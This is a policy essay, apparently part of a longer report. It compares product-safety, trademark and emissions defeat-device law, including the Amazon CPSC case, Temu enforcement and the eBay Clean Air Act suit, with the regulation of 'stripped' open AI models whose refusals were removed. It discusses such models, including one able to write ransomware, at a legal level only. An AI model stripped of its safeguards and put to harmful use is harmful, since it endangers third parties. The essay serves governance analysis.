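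The law seems to have helped. The agency counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal 2008 and 34 in fiscal 2011, and recalls involving lead fell from 19 to four. The 2008 figure was probably inflated because the scandal had prompted a search for lead, much as defence contractors searched their old stock for counterfeit chips in 2011. Makers of handmade toys reasonably complained that testing a small batch could cost more than the batch would earn, and in 2011 Congress excused small producers from some of the independent tests.

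A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issues it. Mattel had an American head office, a valuable brand and retailers that could stop selling its toys. A seller who ships toys individually from abroad to American homes may have none of these, and the agency can do little to punish such a seller for never having the toys tested.

### What test buyers found

Toy Industries of Europe's *The online toy safety gap* (2025) reports on 70 toys that the trade association bought on seven platforms, including Amazon, Shein and Temu. An accredited laboratory found that 67 of them broke at least one EU rule and that 60 (86%) had a fault that could injure a child. The 86% excludes toys whose only problem was paperwork, such as a missing address. The most common fault, found in 26 toys, was small parts that could choke a young child. In seven toys a child could reach the batteries, and one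 rattle was so weak that it broke in the post.

The association speaks for established toy makers, who compete with these sellers and want tougher enforcement against them. It also chose only toys with no brand or an unknown one, all from sellers outside the EU, and acknowledges that the results do not describe everything on these platforms. Thirteen of the 70 were lookalikes of toys already known to be dangerous, and all 13 failed. Without them, the rate is slightly lower:

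(60 − 13) ÷ (70 − 13) = 47 ÷ 57 ≈ 82%

Official checks have found many unsafe or non-compliant toys. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* reports that more than half of 20,000 toys and small electrical appliances inspected between April and June 2025 broke EU rules. The inspectors concentrated on parcels from Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon. In a 2021 project by CASP, a programme in which European safety authorities test products together, 53 toys from sellers outside the EU posed a serious risk.

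It is harder to tell how much of this is specific to marketplaces, because none of these exercises included similar unbranded toys from ordinary shops. The European Commission (2026) reported that 81% of radio-controlled toys failed in tests where a third of the toys came from shops. But those failures concerned radio interference and missing markings or instructions, so they offer little evidence about choking.

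Taking down a listing for an unsafe toy often achieves little because other sellers may still offer the same product. At the end of 2024, the EU's public database of dangerous products, Safety Gate, added a toy giraffe whose suction cups came off and could choke a child. The marketplace selling it removed the listing. In 2025, Toy Industries of Europe bought what looked like the same giraffe from three sellers on three platforms, and the cups came off all three. Each seller named a different manufacturer.

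### The Amazon safety case

American regulators have tried to make the marketplace itself carry out the recall. In July 2021, the CPSC brought a case against Amazon over products that other companies sold through Fulfilment by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores, packs and delivers sellers' stock. The case covered more than 400,000 items, none of them toys. According to the CPSC, they were carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

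CBS News reports that Amazon did not dispute that the products were hazardous, only that it was the right company to recall them. The agency can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to recall a product, but not a "third-party logistics provider", which the statute describes as someone who solely receives, holds or transports goods without owning them. Amazon said this described its role exactly. According to Illinois Lawyer Now (2025), the company argued that the statute's definition of "distributor" was ambiguous, so courts should use the traditional meaning, under which a distributor owns the goods it passes on.

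The commission found the definition of a distributor unambiguous. The definition, quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), covers anyone to whom a product is "delivered or sold for purposes of distribution in commerce". The commission's reading seems stronger, because the words "delivered or" would add almost nothing if only owners could be distributors. It is also hard to see how Amazon "solely" stores and transports goods when it runs the shop, takes the payment and handles the returns. Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety* objects to Amazon's comparison of itself with a delivery service, which doesn't choose which products to show the customer.

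Amazon's position has some merit. A firm that stores boxes for a hundred small merchants can't easily test what is in them, and would charge the merchants more if it had to pay for recalls. But the commission's reasoning need not apply to a firm that only stores boxes, because the exception would still protect it.

In July 2024, the commissioners decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor. A second order in January 2025 required Amazon to notify buyers, give a full refund to anyone who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the product, and send the agency monthly progress reports for five years, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

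Amazon (2025) sued the agency in the federal district court in Maryland that March. It repeated that it was a logistics provider, and argued that the agency had no power to order some of the remedies and that it was unconstitutional for the same commissioners to bring a case and then judge it. Any manufacturer facing a recall order could make the constitutional argument, since it has nothing to do with marketplaces. The two sides began discussing a settlement in December 2025. They were still negotiating in February 2026, when the judge gave them more time, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026).

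The case did not settle. According to CPSC, the court granted the agency summary judgment on 24 November 2026, deciding the case without a trial, and dismissed Amazon's complaint. Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency's Recall Order* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg Law summary, describes the order as sealed, so other marketplaces may have to wait to learn how broadly the judge reasoned. An appeal is possible, since Amazon told Dow Jones that it was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

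The case took more than five years, and by then any child who wore the sleepwear in 2021 had outgrown it. Amazon says it had already carried out many of the remedies, so buyers may not have had to wait for the judge. The commission's decision also covers only goods that passed through Amazon's warehouses. If a seller stores its own stock and ships it to the buyer, Amazon never takes delivery, and the commission's main argument does not apply.

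Who handles a recall affects how easily parents can get a refund. CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled* concerns a choking hazard in a set sold on Amazon by a seller called Chillife Official. To get a partial refund of $5.40, parents had to cut the toy's strings, write "DESTROYED" on it in permanent marker and email a photograph to the seller. CPSC's *SHEIN Distribution Corporation Recalls Baby Rattle and Teether Toy Sets* describes a recall by one of SHEIN's own companies, which only required parents to confirm that they had thrown the toys away. Parents are more likely to complete the second procedure, and SHEIN's company is easier to find if the refund doesn't arrive.

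### When an injured buyer sues

Recall orders don't compensate injured people, who have to sue for damages, usually under state law. Most American states apply strict liability to defective products, so the seller pays even if it wasn't careless. But it is again unclear whether Amazon counts as the seller.

| Case | What happened | Who stored and shipped the product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke and the recoiling leash blinded a woman in one eye | The outside seller | Three federal appeal judges ruled against Amazon, 2–1, but the full court set the ruling aside and the parties settled |
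| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | A replacement laptop battery exploded and burned its owner | Amazon | Amazon can be strictly liable |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | Amazon is not a seller |

Amazon's control over the sale explains the first two results. In *Oberdorf*, nobody could find the seller of the collar. The majority stressed that Amazon controlled communication between buyers and sellers and could remove a seller at any time. The California court reviewed Amazon's role in the battery sale, from taking the payment to shipping the battery in an Amazon box, and concluded that the company had placed itself between the seller and the buyer.

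Amazon had just as much control over the remote control in *McMillan*, and it won. The Texas Supreme Court asked instead who had owned the product. Under Texas law, it held, a company that never held title and so never gave it up is not a seller, however much it did to bring about the sale. Control therefore matters only in states whose courts treat it as the test. (Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, gave Amazon only partial protection in *Oberdorf*.)

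The ownership test lets a company tell in advance whether it will be liable, but it also lets a platform avoid liability by arranging the paperwork so that it never owns the products. The control test puts the cost on a company that can remove a dangerous product, and it gives the victim someone to sue. Honest small sellers will pay part of that cost through higher fees. Amazon compromised in August 2021, two months after its victory in Texas, by announcing that it would itself pay injury and damage claims of under $1,000. The EU has addressed the question by legislation, and its new Product Liability Directive can make some marketplaces liable for products sold from 9 December 2026.

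The difference between control and ownership also matters for model hubs, which control the files they host but rarely own the models. A test based on ownership would almost always exempt them from responsibility.

### What a marketplace has to know about fakes

In trademark cases, the main issue is usually how much the marketplace knew. In the leading American decision, *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany had shown that much of the silver jewellery sold under its name on eBay was counterfeit, and eBay knew this in general terms. A federal appeals court in New York held that general knowledge did not make eBay liable for its sellers' infringement. eBay had to know which particular listings were fake, or deliberately avoid finding out, and then continue serving those sellers. It had removed the listings that Tiffany reported.

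The rule leaves most of the searching to the brand owner. This is partly reasonable, because Tiffany can recognise a fake Tiffany bracelet better than eBay can. But the rule does nothing about an unbranded toy giraffe that copies no one's product, because no company has a reason to look for it. The same is true of most stripped models that are openly labelled as such.

European courts have been somewhat stricter. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its legal protection as a neutral host if it takes an active role, for example by helping sellers present or promote their offers. Even a neutral marketplace loses that protection if it knew facts from which a diligent business would have realised that an offer was illegal and failed to act quickly, so it cannot always wait for a perfect complaint. *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022) went further, holding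 that Amazon itself might be using a trademark when an outside seller advertised fake red-soled shoes, if shoppers could get the impression that Amazon was selling them. Amazon could help create that impression by showing its own and outside sellers' offers in the same style, and by storing and delivering the goods for both. The court left national judges to decide whether shoppers could get that impression.

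In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed a related kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated music. An appeals court threw out the amount, and the Supreme Court then ruled for Cox. Under the ruling, a company that knows its customers are infringing copyright is responsible only if it intended its service to be used that way, meaning it encouraged the infringement or designed the service for it.

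The decision is about copyright and does not overrule *Tiffany*, which rests on a separate Supreme Court trademark decision. Marketplaces will probably argue that courts should now require intent in trademark cases too. If they succeed, a platform that ignored a specific report of a fake might escape liability. None of this affects the Amazon safety case, because a distributor's duty to recall a dangerous product doesn't depend on what it knew or intended.

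### Duties that apply without any fault

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024, a host's liability also depends on what it knows. A company that stores material for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything. A marketplace can lose this protection against consumer-law claims if an ordinary shopper would think the platform was supplying the product.

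The act also imposes duties that apply even when a platform doesn't know about any particular illegal item. A platform must give people a way to report illegal content and explain its decisions to remove things. Marketplaces above a certain size must collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before letting the trader sell, and try to check them. If a marketplace learns that a trader has sold something illegal on its site, it must tell everyone who bought the item in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create.

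The INFORM Consumers Act, the American law on identifying online sellers, took effect in June 2023. It covers "high-volume" sellers, which The Fashion Law's *Temu to Pay $2M in First-Ever INFORM Consumers Act Case* describes as those with at least 200 transactions and $5,000 in revenue. Marketplaces must collect and verify details such as these sellers' bank accounts, tax numbers and contact information, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Larger sellers must also show buyers a name and address. The bank account is probably the most useful detail, because a seller who invents an address still wants to be paid. A similar law would miss most repackagers of AI models, because they have no sales.

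The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, requires marketplaces to register with the Safety Gate system, obey an official order to remove a dangerous product within two working days, and deal with other safety reports within three. They must also contact buyers directly about recalls. Each listing must identify the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a "responsible person" inside the EU whom authorities can contact.

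Sellers can easily turn that last requirement into a formality. Toy Industries of Europe points out that marketplaces don't have to check that the responsible person's address is real or that the person has an agreement with the manufacturer. Eight of these responsible persons appeared on 38 of the 70 toys it tested, and all 38 were unsafe. Some addresses had the wrong postcode or seemed to be private homes. In 11 cases, the name in the listing didn't match the one that came with the toy.

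Test certificates were also unreliable. A set of light-up "trick thumbs" had three certificates online, two of them identical. They appeared to be for a different product from a different factory, and they covered the wrong safety tests. The toy then failed the electrical test it should have passed. One seller described a wooden rattle as ideal for babies of six months and up, but warned on the same page that it was unsuitable for children under three. Sellers of AI toys have used conflicting age ranges in the same way.

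The EU's new toy regulation is meant to make such documents easier to check. It entered into force in January 2026, but most of it applies only from August 2030. Each type of toy will then need a digital product passport, an online record that shoppers and inspectors can open by scanning a code on the toy or its packaging. The passport will replace the manufacturer's paper declaration that the toy meets EU rules, and marketplaces will have to make the passport available in the listing. Customs officers will be able to check automatically whether a passport is on the EU's register.

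Passport checks should catch sellers who have no documents at all, and a certificate for the wrong toy will be easier to spot. But the manufacturer fills in the passport, so a dishonest one can make a false declaration, as with the CE mark. The passport also describes a type of toy rather than an individual one, so a code copied from a safe toy giraffe onto a dangerous one would not raise an alert, whereas a reused medicine code does. Someone would still have to test the toy itself, for example by pulling at its suction cups, to find out whether it is safe.

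### Enforcement against Temu

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace known for very low prices, has given regulators the chance to try out several of these laws.

| Date | Authority | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | U.S. Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Identifying sellers | $2 million settlement |
| May 2026 | European Commission | Assessing the risk of illegal products | €200 million fine |
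| October 2026 | State of Texas | Data security and product safety | $3 million settlement |
| November 2026 | European Commission | Reducing the risk of illegal products | Preliminary finding against Temu |

In the first American case, which was also the first under the INFORM Act, the Justice Department alleged that Temu had not properly shown buyers certain details about its high-volume sellers, including addresses, and had not consistently offered the required ways to report suspicious activity. The complaint was about disclosure, so the government didn't have to show that any product was dangerous.

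*Temu agrees to new data security, product safety standards* (Rains, 2026) reports that Temu accepted new product safety standards in Texas as part of a wider settlement. Temu will pay for independent safety tests every year to find products containing dangerous chemicals and materials, according to *Chinese online retailer Temu agrees to data privacy curbs in Texas lawsuit* (Godoy and Shepardson, 2026). *Temu faces $8m per failed audit under Texas data settlement* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Temu would owe $8 million for each failed audit, but that it chooses and pays the auditors. Those audits may cover only how Temu handles customers' data. If they also cover product safety, the arrangement is weak because an auditor who fails Temu may not be hired again the next year.

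The European fine against Temu, at €200 million, is far larger. It was the biggest so far under the Digital Services Act, ahead of a €120 million penalty against X (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The Commission fined Temu over its 2024 risk assessment, not for selling a particular dangerous toy. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based the assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and badly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. In test purchases made for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

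This approach avoids the problem that defeated Tiffany, because the Commission didn't need to prove that Temu knew about any particular listing, only that it had not properly assessed its own service. The drawback is that a company can comply by writing a better assessment. In October the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu mostly promised to gather information: a risk analysis specific to its platform, reliable measurements of whether its precautions work, and a study of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods.

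The second case concerns what Temu does about the risk. On 17 November, the European Commission described Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers as ineffective or weak (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it gets. It classes toys as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. A trader can commit many serious violations before Temu suspends any of the trader's shops, and if Temu closes one, the trader can keep the others.

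Temu can still contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's objections would apply to many platforms that remove individual items but take no action against the people who post them. Hugging Face did this with some of the prolific uploaders of models made to imitate real people.

### Have unsafe listings become rarer?

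Marketplaces have become better at providing information. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on an official check of nearly 1,700 listings on 35 marketplaces. In 2026, 91% of the marketplaces had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. All of them had a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. The sellers' information was much less complete. Only 58% of listings had the manufacturer's details, the responsible person and the product identification, and authorities sent out 560 orders about the rest. The inspectors looked at childcare and gym products, not toys, and checked the information in the listings without testing the products.

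There is no comparable evidence that the toys have become safer. In 2025, unlike the year before, Toy Industries of Europe found seller information on every listing it used, but 86% of the toys were still dangerous. All the sellers were outside the EU, and the association did not check whether their information was accurate.

Toy Industries of Europe's three rounds of tests don't establish a trend in either direction. In the earliest, described in Preschool News' *Toy industry calls for laws to enforce online marketplaces*, 76% of the toys tested were dangerous. The figure was 80% in 2024 and 86% in 2025. But Toy Industries of Europe (2024) bought from sellers inside and outside the EU, while the 2025 round left out EU sellers and added known failures, and those changes could account for the entire increase. The British consumer group Which?, in *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces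 'illegal' to sell*, saw little improvement on most of the marketplaces it had tested three years earlier.

Toy Industries of Europe made a more direct comparison by buying ten toys that looked identical to ones that had failed in 2024. Each was on sale on the same platform as before, in some cases from the same seller. All ten failed, and some buyers had described the faults in their reviews. Because the association chose toys that were still available, the result doesn't show how many others the platforms had removed for good. It does show that the platforms missed some unsafe products they could have found by searching their customers' reviews.

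It may be too early to expect much from the newest rules. The General Product Safety Regulation had applied for less than a year when the association published its 2025 results, and the Commission didn't fine Temu until the following May. An authority could gather better evidence by buying a random sample of the same kinds of toys every year and having the same laboratory test them. The annual tests in the Texas settlement could provide some of this evidence for Temu if someone other than Temu chooses the products and the state publishes the results.

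## Emissions defeat devices: products bought to remove a safeguard

No parent wants a rattle that breaks into pieces a baby can choke on, so better information helps parents avoid unsafe toys. Information does much less to deter buyers who know what is wrong with a product and want it for that reason, as most users of stripped models do.

Economists call a counterfeit deceptive if the buyer thinks it is real, and non-deceptive if the buyer knows it is fake. *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1988) models the non-deceptive trade. In the model, people pay more for a fake than for an unbranded product of similar quality because the label carries prestige. As copies spread, the label impresses others less, which harms people who bought the genuine product.

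Proof of origin helps only against the deceptive trade, in which buyers don't know what they are getting. Border inspection doesn't depend on the buyer's cooperation, so it can reduce both that trade and sales to people who knowingly buy the product. Grossman and Shapiro analysed border inspection for deceptive counterfeits in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*.

Many American truck owners have bought emissions defeat devices to remove a safeguard, and people download stripped models for the same reason. Fake handbags are a less close match, because their buyers want the brand.

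### How trucks lose their pollution controls

A defeat device is a part or software that bypasses or disables a vehicle's pollution controls. Owners install them for more power, better mileage or a different look, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. Some also want to avoid an expensive repair. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that many people convicted of this work say they were helping owners who couldn't afford to fix their pollution controls. The owner benefits, while other people breathe the extra nitrogen oxides and soot.

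The federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2d Cir. 2025) describes how one product works, based on the government's allegations. The owner plugs a small device into the truck's diagnostic port. A phone app connects the device to an online library of "tunes", programs that change how the engine runs, and the owner chooses one to install. Independent technicians write the tunes, many of which are "delete tunes" that can switch off the emissions controls.

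Other sellers do the work remotely. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a man who charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable monitoring software from home. The prosecutor said the trucks then emitted 30 to 1,200 times as much pollution as legal ones.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges over defeat devices it had put in its own cars to cheat emissions tests, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Owners who add a device themselves, by contrast, are not victims of deception. Even people reselling modified vehicles can be open about the change. In three months of 2017, the government found more than 50 advertisements, in over 20 states, for vehicles "deleted" with EZ Lynk's system.

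### The ban and the damage

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to make, sell, offer for sale or install a part if "a principal effect" of it is to defeat a vehicle's emissions controls. The ban applies only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that people are buying or using the part for that purpose. Defeating the controls doesn't have to be the part's only important effect.

Before Congress adopted this wording in 1990, a trade association for parts makers objected to an earlier version. It argued that manufacturers couldn't judge whether tampering was a principal use of a part that also had legitimate uses, and asked Congress to require proof of intent. Congress didn't add that requirement, so a manufacturer can't escape the ban just by saying it never meant the part for tampering.

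The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to measure the damage in 2020. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that people removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, and that these trucks will emit over 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides during their lifetimes:

570,000 tons ÷ 550,000 trucks ≈ 1 ton per truck

Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* quotes the agency as saying that the altered trucks affect air quality as much as adding more than 9 million legal diesel pickups would. Each altered truck therefore does as much damage as about 16 legal ones.

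According to DieselNet, the altered trucks make up about 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with emissions controls. EPA cautions that its report covers only cases the agency investigated, so it does not estimate how common tampering is. The report also leaves out trucks heavier than large pickups, so the real number of altered trucks is probably higher.

EPA made these devices a national enforcement priority and pursued the companies that made and sold them. That is sensible, because one business can supply thousands of trucks. Guillén lists the penalties in several of the cases:

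| Seller | Scale | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina man and his company | Over 250,000 devices | $7 million civil penalty, $3 million in criminal fines |
| Another North Carolina man | Over 14,000 devices | One year in prison, $1.3 million civil penalty |
| Illinois man | Tens of thousands of devices | Three years' probation, $50,000 fine, $600,000 civil penalty |
| Idaho man and his businesses | Hundreds of vehicles | Four months in prison, $1 million fine |

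In the largest case, the penalties were small for each device:

$10,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = $40

Some dealers sold EZ Lynk's system with delete tunes for $1,349 or more, so a seller could probably treat a penalty of $40 a device as a cost of doing business. Prison is a more serious threat. An official warning evidently did not deter the man who sold 14,000 devices, who carried on after EPA warned him in 2015.

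### The case against eBay

A large marketplace looks like a better place to enforce the rules than any single seller. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued eBay on EPA's behalf, alleging that it had sold, offered or caused the sale of defeat devices. Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024) gives the alleged number as 343,011. The lawsuit also covered pesticides and products containing methylene chloride, a toxic solvent.

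Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the whole case on 30 September 2024. Goldman quotes the main reasons in *eBay Isn’t Liable for Merchants’ Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*. Merchant held that a company sells an item only if it has "the physical item or its title", and eBay had neither. The government also argued that eBay had caused the sales by creating listings, influencing search results and sending coupons, but Merchant did not think this amounted to inducing the sales. Amazon, by contrast, lost its own safety case over goods that it stored in its warehouses.

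Merchant also ruled that eBay was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress feared that websites with millions of posts would restrict far too many of them if they were liable for each one. A service loses the protection if it contributes directly and materially to what makes the content illegal, which takes more than displaying it. One company, for example, lost its protection because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records, which it then supplied to customers.

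The government argued that eBay controlled every aspect of the transactions, so the sales were its own conduct. Judge Merchant found that eBay's automatic emails and payment software were neutral and did nothing to make the products illegal. eBay could have avoided liability only by checking its users' listings, the burden Congress wanted to spare websites. The government's argument was still reasonable, because a defeat device causes pollution no matter what its listing says, and selling hardware is not obviously the same as publishing words.

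The government might have succeeded with another kind of claim. The law on methylene chloride also covers companies that introduce a product into commerce, and eBay did not convince Merchant that this wording excluded it. eBay still won on that claim because of Section 230. Goldman points out that it would not have applied if the government had brought criminal charges.

The government appealed, then asked for more time in February 2025 because the new acting solicitor general had not decided whether to authorise the appeal. It dropped the case on 24 April, according to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025) by Sidley, a law firm that has represented eBay. The dismissal stands, but no appeals court has reviewed Merchant's reasoning.

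### When a platform helps its users break the law

In March 2024, EZ Lynk also won a dismissal under Section 230 by arguing that it only published tunes written by other people. The Second Circuit overturned that decision in August 2025. The government alleges that EZ Lynk showed its system to makers of delete tunes before the launch, that it ran a Facebook group with one of them, and that its support staff helped customers whose deletions went wrong. The government has yet to prove these allegations, but the court held that, if true, they show EZ Lynk encouraged the illegal tunes and was not a neutral intermediary.

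The court did not decide whether software counts as "information" under Section 230, but it noted that at least two other federal appeals courts have said it does, one of them in a case about a malicious app in Apple's App Store. By that reasoning, a model hub that merely hosts a stripped model would have a good claim to protection in a civil case, much stronger than that of a company that helped a producer strip the model.

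### The retreat from enforcement

The ban is still law, but the federal government has largely stopped treating violations as crimes. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices. CBS News reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations.

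The Justice Department curbed criminal prosecutions for vehicle tampering on the theory that the law doesn't require anyone to maintain a vehicle's diagnostic software, so tampering with it is only a civil offence. EPA's career lawyers disagreed, because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. The department also wanted to avoid "overcriminalization", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026).

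Convicted people and companies then got relief too. In March a court ended one company's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), which represented the company. On 3 July Trump pardoned nine more people, including all four men in the table of penalties.

Trump described their crimes as "fixing their car". *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (Marquette, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of 29 June directs EPA not to prioritise civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. Removing the pollution controls does the opposite, so that part of the memo offers little to sellers of delete tunes.

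EPA also proposed in July to end the automatic slowdown of diesel trucks that run out of the exhaust fluid their pollution controls need. NRDC and other environmental groups oppose the change. Their *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) warns that it would encourage tampering and that a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much as a truck with it.

Some civil enforcement continues. PPC Land's *DOJ demands Apple, Google and Amazon unmask 100,000 car app users* reports that the government, which is still suing EZ Lynk, demanded details of everyone who had downloaded the company's app and asked Amazon and Walmart for names and addresses. A case against one seller can therefore intrude on the privacy of many customers, some of whom may have done nothing illegal.

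A future president could resume prosecutions, since the rules against defeat devices haven't changed. But a ban like this depends heavily on officials who want to enforce it, because neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to complain.

### How well the comparison holds

A stripped model is more like a truck with its emissions controls removed than like a defeat device. The device's counterpart is the program that automates the removal of refusals. A judge asked to name the stripped model's principal effect might reasonably say that it produces text. Removing refusals is its principal effect only in comparison with the official release, so a ban on stripped models would have to make that comparison explicit.

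Lawmakers could still usefully copy Congress's focus on effects instead of intent, because an uploader can get around a rule about purpose, such as Hugging Face's rule on hacking, by rewriting the model's description.

Removing safeguards can harm strangers in both cases, but the harm is much more predictable with trucks. Every mile driven in a truck without its emissions controls adds extra pollution, so EPA could estimate the damage from the number of trucks. The same stripped model can help one person write a novel, which harms nobody, and help another commit fraud. Nobody knows the average harm per download, which makes a ban on every copy harder to justify.

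Lawful uses complicate both bans. People who race trucks on closed tracks have a reason to want more power, although there is a long-running dispute over how far the Clean Air Act lets them alter vehicles built for the road. The racing argument doesn't cover much of what EZ Lynk's customers described, which included daily driving on public roads. Federal rules also allow for legitimate reprogramming tools, and the Second Circuit said its decision would not affect them unless defeating emissions controls was one of their principal effects. Stripped models probably have a larger share of lawful uses, including fiction and safety research, so a ban on them would need broader exceptions.

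Rules aimed at sellers suit defeat devices because sellers have sales records that investigators can read and revenue that courts can take. Among suppliers of stripped models, only the paid services have such records and revenue.

### Free files and free speech

The comparison with defeat devices fails mainly because most stripped models are free. It matters less that models are software, since delete tunes are too. But EZ Lynk's customers needed a physical device, and the man who altered trucks from home had to collect payment for each one. If EPA closes a business like that, its customers have to find another supplier and pay again. Anyone who has a stripped model, however, can copy it for everyone else at almost no cost.

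Merchant's definition of a seller also does not fit model hubs well. Unlike eBay, a hub holds the item, but it generally gives it away, so a ban on selling would not cover it. A law that covered free files would have to restrict publication, and an American publisher could object that the First Amendment protects the file as speech.

That objection is serious but not decisive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Publishers of stripped models could argue that a ban on models would be different, because the government would be deciding which answers people may read. That argument is strongest for models that answer political questions the original refused, and weaker for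 a model whose main attraction is that it will write ransomware. Most people download a model's weights to run it, and hardly anyone reads them to learn what the publisher thinks.

A narrow ban on publishing models that help with specific serious crimes would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on every model without refusals. A ban on research papers about how refusal works would be even harder to defend. Lawmakers could avoid much of this legal problem by regulating only businesses that charge for access to stripped models or build them into paid apps, but most of the free models would stay online.

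## What the law asks of those who modify or host a model

European law treats a free model download much like a sale if someone supplies it as part of a business. Each party's duties depend on its place in the supply chain. Suppose a hobbyist strips the safeguards from a chatbot with eight billion weights and posts it for free. A repackager compresses it, a hub hosts both versions, and a small company builds the compressed copy into a paid app. Under current law, the app company has by far the most duties, and the hobbyist has almost none.

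### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

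The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025) published guidelines. The Commission considers them a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

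A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. If the original developer trained the chatbot on 15 trillion tokens and the hobbyist trained it further on 10 million, the sums are:

Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³

Hobbyist's training: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

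Shortfall: 2.4 × 10²³ ÷ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ = 500,000

The hobbyist is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so a bigger model would not change the result. The hobbyist would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. The repackager is even further from the threshold, because compressing a model takes very little computing power.

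The hobbyist would also have been exempt under other versions of the test. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's summary, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, gives the earlier draft's threshold, which was much lower.

| Version of the test | Threshold in operations | Hobbyist falls short by a factor of |
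|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's compute | 2.4 × 10²³ | 500,000 |
| Original's compute unknown, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | about 69,000 |
| 2025 draft | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 6,000 |

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, and it may change its approach as the technology develops.

Even a hobbyist who crossed the threshold would have few duties. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but neither concerns whether the model refuses harmful requests.

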